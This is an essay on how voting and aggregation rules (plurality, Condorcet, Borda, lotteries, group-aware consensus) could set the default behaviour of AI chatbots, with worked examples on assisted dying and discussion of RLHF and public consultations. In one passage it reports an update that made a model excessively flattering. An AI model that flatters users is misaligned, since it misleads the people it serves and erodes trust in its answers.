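# Majority, Median or Proportional Rules for Setting the Default Values of AI Systems

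## What an AI default is and how votes could set one

An AI default is how an AI system behaves when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given a relevant instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have defaults for small things, like the length of an answer, and for contested ones, like whether an answer about abortion comes with a moral view attached. Users disagree about the contested defaults, but the company that trains the system has to choose defaults for all of them. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's differing preferences into one collective result, includes procedures for doing this, called aggregation rules. Such a rule might give the whole result to whichever option wins a vote, choose the position in the middle, or give each view influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it. These rules can produce different defaults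 from the same, quite ordinary set of votes.

### Why some default is unavoidable

Suppose a woman whose father is dying asks a chatbot how assisted dying works in her country, where it is legal. The model could explain only the law. It could also add a sentence saying that many people have moral objections and that palliative care is an alternative, or it could strongly urge her to reconsider. Its response is a default because she hasn't mentioned her own views or the tone she wants, and the business running the chatbot may never have considered the question.

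Declining to answer does not avoid the choice of a default. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) called refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Asking the woman which tone she would like is also a behaviour that somebody has to choose, and it would be tiresome if it happened with every question.

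Under that edition's default for a related case, a model asked "Should euthanasia be legal?" should generally set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives and take no stance. A model asked whether slavery should be legal, however, should state clearly that slavery is wrong. Neutrality therefore depends on a prior judgement about which questions are open. OpenAI acknowledged that the principle "may be controversial", since it can leave a model neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

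OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone is not enough for a model to work out the right behaviour. Intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective standard of success, but "helpful and safe" has no such standard. Greater intelligence also does not determine how a model should trade one value against another.

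### Where developers set defaults

The least visible source of a default is the comparison data used in training. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Human evaluators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers to match those picks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If evaluators tend to like answers on assisted dying that carry a brief moral note, the note can become the default without anyone writing it down. Because evaluators disagree, this training already aggregates preferences, though few of the people involved would call it a vote.

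Developers also set defaults in writing. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution. These documents can also shape the comparison data. OpenAI intended the first Spec, introduced in 2024, partly as guidance for the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses.

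Models do not fully follow the specifications their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025), an evaluation of how well they do so, points to significant gaps, including an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI replaced its 2025 Spec in October 2026 and says its models do not yet fully reflect the new one either, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new edition also relies more on judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions do not address. This makes a default harder to identify from the text and harder to put on a ballot, but the model still has one, because it gives the woman asking about her father one answer rather than another.

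Finally, defaults can be set at deployment. Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI can attach system messages that vary the model's behaviour by product or by the user's age, so different groups of users can get different defaults without anyone training a new model. A business building on the model can also add its own standing instructions. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it answers no. The developer's instruction overrides the default, but OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A user who doesn't know about it couldn't tell the override from a default.

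### Limits, defaults and what users may change

Some behaviour is not open to choice in this way. Anthropic's short list of "hard constraints" for Claude includes never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. OpenAI also separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which it describes as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. A vote on defaults would have to respect such limits and any rights that no vote may override.

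OpenAI has two kinds of default, which differ in how a user can override them. A user can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding a user-level default, such as objectivity on contested questions, takes an explicit request. The October 2026 edition keeps this arrangement. According to Newsroom America's summary, users can ask for answers from a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses that they would like it. The edition also drops most of the detailed guidance on style, and the model now adapts its style to the person. Many questions, such as whether to use bullet points, therefore don't need a collective decision. The questions left for a vote are those where the company does not want the model to guess what the user wants.

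Somebody has to decide what counts as a default before anyone can vote on it, and the line between limits and defaults can move. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found the chain of command, the order in which instructions take priority, fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the level nobody can override to the level users can override.

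A default may still be worth voting on even if a user can change it with one sentence. The ease of changing it lowers the stakes for the losing side, since a person who wants the law explained without a moral note can say so. But that person has to know the note is optional, and a woman in the middle of a family crisis is unlikely to be thinking about system settings. The default may also affect what people come to believe. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) discusses the concern that a model with a built-in moral leaning could shift its users' moral inclinations for weeks, and perhaps their real decisions too. The effect could be strong because a model can tailor its counterarguments to each person, or weak because reasoning without emotional resonance often fails to change moral judgements.

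### One hundred people and three answers

Suppose there are three possible defaults for questions like the woman's. Option A is to answer without moral caution, option B is to add a brief note of moral caution, and option C is to strongly discourage assisted dying. One hundred people rank them as follows (the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy).

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
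|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 15 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 35 | C | B | A |

On first choices alone, A gets 40 votes, C gets 35 and B gets 25. A is the plurality winner, the option with the most first choices. But it has less than half of them, and 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A.

Head-to-head votes give a different answer. Against A, B has the 25 people who put it first and the 35 who put C first, and wins 60 to 40. Against C, it wins 65 to 35. An option that beats every other option in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. (A also beats C, by 55 to 45, so C loses both of its contests.)

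The options also lie on a line, from least caution to most. The median position is the point on that line with no more than half of the people on either side of it. With 40 people at A and 35 at C, the median is B. B is also the Condorcet winner because of how people's preferences are arranged. Nobody in the table ranks B last, so everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in a given direction. When preferences have that shape, the people at the median and everyone on one side of them all prefer the median to any option on the other side, and together they make up at least half of the voters.

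A lottery rule picks each option with a probability equal to its share of first choices: 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C. Theorists also call it random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing one person at random and adopting that person's favourite. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models already produce answers with some randomness, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. Over many conversations, each option comes up in proportion to its support, although any one user sees only a single draw. The drawback is that C, which loses to both other options head to head, comes up more often than B, which beats them both.

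People reasonably call both plurality voting and head-to-head majority voting "majoritarian", because both give the whole result to one option however narrow the win. Here plurality selects A and head-to-head voting selects B, so the complaint that majority rule ignores the middle is fair against plurality but not, in this example, against head-to-head voting. Both rules, and the median as well, are open to the complaint that they give the 35 supporters of C no chance of their first choice. Many arguments about majorities and AI could go wrong because the two sides have different rules in mind.

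Plurality can also go wrong when options are nearly identical, as Conitzer and colleagues point out a chatbot's candidate answers may often be. Suppose A appears on the ballot in two wordings, and its 40 supporters split evenly between them. C now wins with 35 first choices, although 55 people prefer either wording of A to C. The split changes neither B's head-to-head victories nor the lottery's overall odds.

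The options in this example fit on a line, but many real ones would not. A note about religious objections, a note about pressure on disabled patients and no note at all have no natural order, so people might rank them in any way. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters in which 12 prefer the first option to the second, 13 prefer the second to the third, and 15 prefer the third to the first. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, and three well-known voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that the difficulty is general. It considers rules that work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options by looking only at how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all these conditions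 lets one fixed person decide everything. Any other rule violates at least one condition, and which one to give up is partly a question of values.

### Why count at all

A company could set the defaults itself instead of holding a vote, as companies mostly do now, but this still settles a disagreement, with only a few people deciding. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Though wide for a firm, this is very narrow participation for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of over 1,000 people, starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

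Conitzer and colleagues expect that drawing on more people in a principled way would make the system fairer, give better answers on questions of fact, and make the result more widely accepted. Better factual answers matter little for assisted dying, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree. The main reasons to consult more people on that question are therefore fairness and acceptance.

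A serious objection to setting defaults by vote is that values should be argued for, and counting votes cannot show who is right. If 60 people out of a hundred prefer B to A, the woman learns what those people prefer, but she gets no reason to think that her father's choice calls for a caution. A ballot also gives a considered view and a passing reaction the same weight, and Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive once their input had moral implications. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is closer to what the objector wants. In it, Anthropic explains its reasons for the behaviour it asks for, and it sought comments from experts in fields including law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

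But argument has not led people to agree about assisted dying, and the woman needs an answer tonight. Choosing a default is also a narrower question than whether assisted dying is right. A person can believe that it is gravely wrong and still think that a chatbot talking to strangers should keep its caution to one sentence. A vote on defaults would collect this second opinion.

Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to count the reasons behind rankings, which a bare ballot leaves out. Each respondent would justify a ranking by citing principles from a fixed menu, the system would learn to rate answers under each principle separately, and the principles would then act as the "voters". But if A rates highest under compassion and C under the protection of vulnerable patients, someone must still choose an aggregation rule to combine the two. The objection seems to me strongest when applied to the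 earlier step of drafting the options, because no way of counting the hundred rankings can show that A, B and C were the right answers to offer.

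## The voting rules that AI training and public consultations already apply

Theorists have worked out the aggregation rule that training on human feedback applies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and those consultations used their own aggregation rules.

### From comparisons to a reward

Training on human feedback begins with a base model that can already write fluent answers. Evaluators compare its answers two at a time. In the assisted-dying case, one evaluator might see option A (no moral caution) beside B (a brief note), while another sees B beside C (strong discouragement). Some developers ask evaluators to rank several answers, then break the ranking into pairs.

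The reward model's score for an answer is called its reward. The usual link between rewards and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers B to A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 0.41 gives about 60%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the evaluators' actual picks as likely as possible. In practice the developer minimises the sum of log(1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)) over all the comparisons, so a pick that the rewards already predict adds little to the sum and a surprising pick adds a lot.

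Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats evaluators as interchangeable, and their conflicting picks as noisy readings of one underlying quality. That is reasonable when people are judging whether a piece of code works, because somebody who picks the broken version has probably made a mistake. But on assisted dying, the 40 people out of a hundred who prefer A to B want a different answer and aren't mistaken, and the reward model records their disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two answers' scores.

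The last step, which trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, also includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Without the penalty, the chatbot can learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates. The weight the developer gives this penalty greatly affects minorities, as the arithmetic further down shows.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda rule

The Borda rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options. Among the hundred people in the assisted-dying example, 60 prefer B to A and 65 prefer B to C, so B scores 125. A scores 40 against B and 55 against C, for a total of 95. C scores 45 against A and 35 against B, for a total of 80.

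Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem connecting the Borda count to the reward model. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any number, the best-fitting rewards put the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

The proof compares the share of contests each answer wins against randomly drawn rivals with the share that the fitted rewards predict. If the prediction is too low, raising that answer's reward improves the fit, and if it is too high, lowering the reward does. The two shares are therefore equal for every answer at the best fit. The predicted share always rises with the reward, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. For the hundred people, the fitted rewards are about 0.41 for B, 0 for A and −0.20 for C, where the zero is arbitrary because only the gaps between rewards matter. These rewards reproduce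 the 60–40, 55–45 and 65–35 splits almost exactly.

The proof's central identity goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and its reappearance in AI training seems to have been accidental. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences can amount to a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's values.

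In this example the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner, but the two can differ. Suppose instead that 55 people rank the options A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Option A has an outright majority of first choices and beats each rival by 55 to 45. Its Borda score is 110, but B scores 145 because 45 people prefer it to A and everybody prefers it to C, so the reward model ranks B first. The majority gets its second choice, which spares the other 45 people their last. The common complaint that training on human feedback is simply majority rule is therefore wrong about this step, at least in the idealised case. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

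The rule's result also depends on which answers the developer happened to sample. In the 55–45 example, B leads only because it beats C unanimously. If C-like answers made up less than a tenth of the sampled rivals, A would overtake B without anyone changing their mind. Near-identical answers, which can split a plurality vote, therefore cause problems under this rule too, as Halpern and colleagues point out. A developer can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Extra paraphrases can then change the result much as extra ballots would, and their number depends more on what the base model tends to generate than on what any evaluator wants.

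The theorem also assumes much more data than any developer has. Evaluators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and one reward model covers every prompt, so its score for an answer about assisted dying partly reflects training on quite different questions. One can therefore say little more than that a working system roughly follows the Borda rule.

### When developers take a majority vote first

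According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI training projects collect several opinions on each pair of answers, then keep only the majority's choice and discard the disagreement as noise. Fitting a reward model to these majority labels produces a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win.

In the original example, this doesn't change the ranking, since B wins two contests, A wins one and C wins none. In the 55–45 example, A wins both of its contests and B wins one, so A, the majority's favourite, moves from second to first, ahead of B. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore determine whether the majority's favourite ranks first.

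The cleaning also removes the margins, since a pair of answers that splits people 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1. With two answers and every label favoring the same one, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the rewards grows, without limit. The final gap therefore depends on when the developer stops training or on other technical settings, not on how many people disagreed. A developer who later wanted to give the 49 percent some influence would need the raw labels, which may not have been kept.

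### From shares to winner-take-all

The reward model only ranks and spaces the answers. How often the chatbot gives each one depends on the last step of training, for which Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution in the ideal case:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y, π_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, and r(y) is its reward. The number β sets how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and it is large when the penalty for drifting is small. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, which is one divided by this β.)

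If people prefer one answer to another by 55 to 45, the fitted gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. Suppose the base model gives each answer half the time. At β = 1, the formula turns the gap back into the original ratio, and the chatbot gives the majority's answer 55% of the time. At β = 10, it raises the ratio to the tenth power, roughly 7.4 to 1, and the share rises to 88%. At β = 50, the chatbot almost never gives the minority's answer. The table shows these results alongside the assisted-dying example with its hundred voters, which also assumes a base model that gives every answer equally often.

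| β | Majority answer, 55–45 split | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 98% | under 1% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | almost 0% | nearly 100% | almost 0% |

With two answers, training on human feedback can be proportional or winner-take-all, depending on a single technical setting, β. With three answers, it is never exactly proportional in the ordinary sense. In the example, the first choices were 40 for A, 25 for B and 35 for C, yet even at β = 1 the chatbot gives B most often and C least. No positive β fixes this, because C has the lowest reward but the second-most first choices.

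The result also depends on the base model. Suppose the base model gave the majority's answer in the two-answer case only 20% of the time, because the text it learned from leaned the other way. The trained chatbot would give that answer about 23% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 10. A gentle push preserves the base model's leaning, which nobody voted for, while a hard push removes both that leaning and most of the minority's share.

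OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reports a penalty weight of 0.02, which is β = 50 in the notation used here. The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, but developers stop well before that, so the table overstates the effect on minority answers in that model. The value still suggests which end of the range developers have worked at. If a developer sets a chatbot to always choose its most likely wording, the leading answer will appear in nearly all conversations, whatever the value of β.

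### What happens to minority views in trained models

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" in 2024 for the extreme case, in which training in effect disregards what the minority prefers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues cite it as a known risk of fitting one reward model to everyone in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They also cite a comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which 21 leading models showed significantly less variation in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. Training that amplifies the most common view could produce this result, but so could learning from similar text, so the comparison alone does not show that the voting rule is responsible.

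Ali and colleagues' experiments, presented at AAAI-26, come closer because they changed the aggregation rule and kept the evaluators the same. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the results were.

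| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, which did hardly better than relying on one arbitrary person. This may be partly because keeping every rating gives the model more examples to learn from, while keeping only the unanimous cases discards most of them. But averaging, like majority voting, reduces each answer to a single label, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. So unless the majority vote dropped many answers that had no majority, the information it discarded must have been useful.

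These figures measure toxicity, though, and a less toxic model does not necessarily give minorities more influence. Another experiment gives more direct evidence of whose views influence the model. Models trained only on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained only on men's, by 0.035, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The choice of raters therefore affects the finished model. For toxicity, however, the choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as the choice between women and men. People within each of these groups also disagreed a good deal, which is a reason not to assume that any group has one preferred default.

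### Anthropic's public constitution

Evaluators in these procedures judge individual answers rather than propose general rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a list of principles for a chatbot. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

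Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The organisers then chose statements by group-aware consensus. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same estimate for every other group. Suppose one group has 60 people and the other 40. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 62 supporters and scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 60% of each group support another statement, it has only 60 supporters but scores 0.36 and ranks higher.

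This works more like a mutual veto. It is not majority rule, since the more popular statement loses, and it is not proportional, since a group's size doesn't affect the calculation. A group of 40 can block a statement as effectively as a group of 60. Only groups that the software detects have this veto, so a small religious minority that mostly votes with one of the two large groups gets no veto of its own.

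The resulting public constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written itself, and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. This is good evidence that public input need not make a chatbot worse, but it is much weaker evidence about contested defaults, because group-aware consensus selects statements that the groups already agree on. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement was included, because the groups did not agree on them. Group-aware consensus might well have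 produced nothing on assisted dying, and the chatbot would still have had to answer the woman.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI worked from concrete cases. It first ran some pilot studies, which led to a few changes to its rulebook, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August 2025 it published a larger exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts on which the ideal behaviour was open to dispute, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

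To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a model read the Spec and rank the same answers as the Spec would require. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Participants never reviewed the Spec itself, so this figure does not measure public approval of it, although it has sometimes been taken that way. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had itself learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Agreement was high on the principles about objectivity, fairness and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These mostly concern what a chatbot may say, where one would expect defaults to be contested.

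OpenAI also looked for consensus, concentrating on preferences shared across the crowd. A model proposed changes to the Spec where the crowd's rankings diverged from it, and a researcher separately drafted others after reading people's reasons. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. They were less likely to change rules with more authority in the Spec's hierarchy.

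There is a reasonable case for that last step. A person ranking four answers to one prompt is not thinking about what happens when a chatbot gives the same answer to millions of people, whereas the reviewers considered, among other things, whether a permissive rule might enable large-scale political manipulation. But the step leaves the decision with the company and gives the public only an advisory role. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists legitimacy among the weaknesses of the exercise. It left disagreements among participants for future research and suggested that there might one day be several sets of defaults.

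### What averaging does to a list of wishes

Some of the same researchers returned to those disagreements a few months later in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria that survey participants had rated or written for each prompt. A criterion might be that the answer should cite evidence or avoid taking sides. People rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), so the data show how much they cared as well as whether they were for or against it.

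The dataset comes in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, including those that contradict each other. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context explained. To score an answer against the full list, the researchers weight each criterion by its average rating and by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. With equal average ratings, a criterion that sixteen people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single participant wrote and nobody else saw.

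The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, the ones with the highest average ratings that are compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. The core criteria include using a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would endorse both, but the second is a moral position, and a religious parent who rejects it would hardly call the answer neutral. Averaging the ratings has settled a contested default, and the four criteria alone don't show how many people objected.

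When nearly a thousand people then ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of the pairs. Much of that difference probably comes from disagreement, since a score can match the average well and still predict many individuals' preferences poorly. The researchers made the combined ranking by averaging the positions that people had given each answer, which is a Borda count. The benchmark for what the crowd wants therefore uses the same rule that is implicit in the reward model. Hitzig and colleagues say that there is no single correct way to aggregate, and that any one score for a divided crowd encodes a particular compromise. They offer the dataset for research and diagnosis, and it does not set the defaults of any product.

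### Who settles contested defaults now

Neither company has let a count of this kind decide its current rulebook. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has Claude behave on divisive political questions somewhat as a judge or civil servant would, giving balanced information and generally keeping its opinions to itself unless the business deploying it has arranged otherwise. Where values conflict more broadly, the constitution favours conduct that a wide range of people could reasonably accept. This standard resembles Borda or group-aware consensus, since breadth of acceptance matters more than the number of enthusiasts. But Anthropic's staff and Claude estimate what people could accept, without anyone measuring it.

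Newsroom America, relaying OpenAI's account of its October 2026 Model Spec, reports that the company still writes the text and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. This process has no stage for aggregating users' preferences. The model is not supposed to aggregate them on its own either. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which decides for itself "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

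The new edition does bring in other people's views in another way, by having the model follow relevant social norms by default. A norm is already a kind of aggregate of what most people in a setting expect, so it tends to reflect the majority's habits. That is mostly harmless for table manners. But on assisted dying, a hospice, a church and a right-to-die society each have settled norms about how to talk to a grieving family, and somebody still has to decide which of them is relevant to the woman's question.

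## The case for majority rule

Take just two of the possible defaults for the woman's question about assisted dying: A, with no moral caution, and B, with a brief note. Of the hundred people, 60 prefer B and 40 prefer A. A majoritarian would make B the default in every conversation and give the 40 nothing. That sounds harsh, but with only two options on the ballot there are strong arguments for it, and they don't assume that the majority is right. (Condorcet did argue that majorities tend to be right, but only on questions that have a correct answer, and only if each voter does better than a coin toss.)

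### May's theorem

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1952) proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the modern list:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
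- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if everybody switches sides, the result switches too, so neither option starts with an advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: a vote that moves towards an option never hurts it, and if the result was a tie, one such move breaks it.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the totals matter. Suppose the hundred people split 50–50 and the rule picks B. If everybody then switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick A, but the totals are still 50–50, so anonymity requires it to pick B again. This contradiction means that an even split has to be a tie. If one person then moves from A to B, positive responsiveness requires B to win at 51–49 and to keep winning as more people join.

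For each of May's conditions, Hansen's (2009) lecture slides give a rule that breaks only that condition. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the options breaks neutrality. An AI company might be tempted to break either condition, by giving ethicists extra votes or by keeping its existing default unless a large majority wanted a change. Some departures are defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a jury rule that favours acquittal, which is justified by the presumption of innocence. Someone who thinks chatbots shouldn't moralise to strangers could argue for a similar presumption in favour of A.

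May considered only rules that return one option or a tie. The lottery rule would give B in 60% of conversations and A in 40%, so it falls outside his theorem. Yet like majority rule, it treats people alike and options alike, and each extra vote for B raises B's share. The theorem therefore shows that the majority should pick the winner if one option has to win outright, but not that majority rule is fairer than a lottery. A legislature usually has to choose one option, because a country needs one law on assisted dying, but a chatbot may not have to, because it holds millions of separate conversations.

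### The chance of getting one's way

The Rae-Taylor theorem, named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, starts from self-interest. It assumes that each person gains 1 if the result matches their preference and 0 if it doesn't, and is equally likely to prefer either option. Majority rule then gives every person the best possible chance of getting their way. With three people voting independently, each person's chance is 75%, because a person loses only when both of the others disagree. The lottery rule gives each of them 67%. If one fixed person decided everything, the other two would get their way half the time.

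In a large group a single vote rarely matters, so the advantage from voting shrinks. With 101 people, each person's chance of getting the default they want is 54% under majority rule and just over 50% under the lottery. But majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side, whatever the group's size. With B as the default, 60 of the hundred get what they want. Under the lottery, 60 people get their way 60% of the time and 40 get it 40% of the time, so an average of 52 get what they want.

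The theorem holds only if each person is equally likely to be on either side. It therefore gives members of a persistent minority, who know in advance that they will lose, no reason to accept majority rule. It also requires everyone to have the same amount at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximizes total benefit. If the 40 people who prefer A cared twice as much as the 60 who prefer B, A would win the weighted vote by 80 to 60.

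### Equal respect

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a moral argument for majority rule in *Law and Disagreement*. People who disagree about justice still have to act together, and they could do so by obeying a sovereign, as Thomas Hobbes proposed. Waldron prefers majority decision because it gives each person's vote "equal weight or equal potential decisiveness" in choosing the group's view, which he regards as a way of respecting persons. Eisgruber (2002) quotes the central passages in *Democracy and Disagreement*, a review of the debate.

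This argument works well against a company that sets contested defaults by itself, because its staff are in the sovereign's position. It works less well against the lottery rule, which gives each of the hundred people an equal chance of deciding. Waldron is also writing about politics, where people need a common course of action, but users who never meet may not need a common answer about assisted dying.

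The principle of equal respect also does not determine whose votes should count. In a later essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, Waldron asks why bare majorities decide cases in appeal courts. One of his examples is *Citizens United*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down part of a campaign finance law by five votes to four. The House of Representatives had passed that law by 240 to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. Similarly, in AI training, a majority of paid evaluators could favour the moral note while a majority of users would rather not have it.

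### Why a third option weakens these arguments

May thought that a choice among many options reduced to a series of choices between two. Kenneth Arrow replied, in a passage Hansen reproduces, that this holds only if the majority preferences form a consistent order. Otherwise many rules meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and the Borda rule, which adds up ranks. In the assisted-dying example, plurality picks A and Borda picks B, so May's conditions aren't enough to determine which is right.

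Which rule this argument supports depends on what people can put on the ballot. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List extended May's conditions to any number of options. If each person casts a single vote, plurality is the only rule that meets them. If people may approve of as many options as they like, the same kind of argument favours approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals. If each of the hundred approved of their top two, B would get 100 approvals, A 55 and C 45. Goodin and List defend plurality only where single-vote ballots are all there is, and they don't defend using such ballots. Their defence of plurality therefore doesn't cover AI developers, whose comparisons contain far more than first choices.

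The Rae-Taylor argument becomes ambiguous in the same way. Plurality's choice, A, gives the most people their first preference. But 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B looks better if the aim is to avoid giving people the answer they like least. The equal-respect argument doesn't favor plurality, Borda or head-to-head voting over the others, because all three count each person once.

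Head-to-head voting preserves more of May's argument than the alternatives do, since B beats both A and C by a simple majority. It fails to produce a winner only when no option beats all the others.

### Cycles and the maximal lottery

Suppose a chatbot must choose between a note about religious objections, a note about pressure on disabled patients, and no note. A third of people rank them in that order. Another third prefer the disability note, then no note, then the religious note. The rest prefer no note, then the religious note, then the disability note. Two-thirds prefer the religious note to the disability note, two-thirds prefer the disability note to no note, and two-thirds prefer no note to the religious note. Whichever option the chatbot chooses, there is another option that two-thirds of people prefer.

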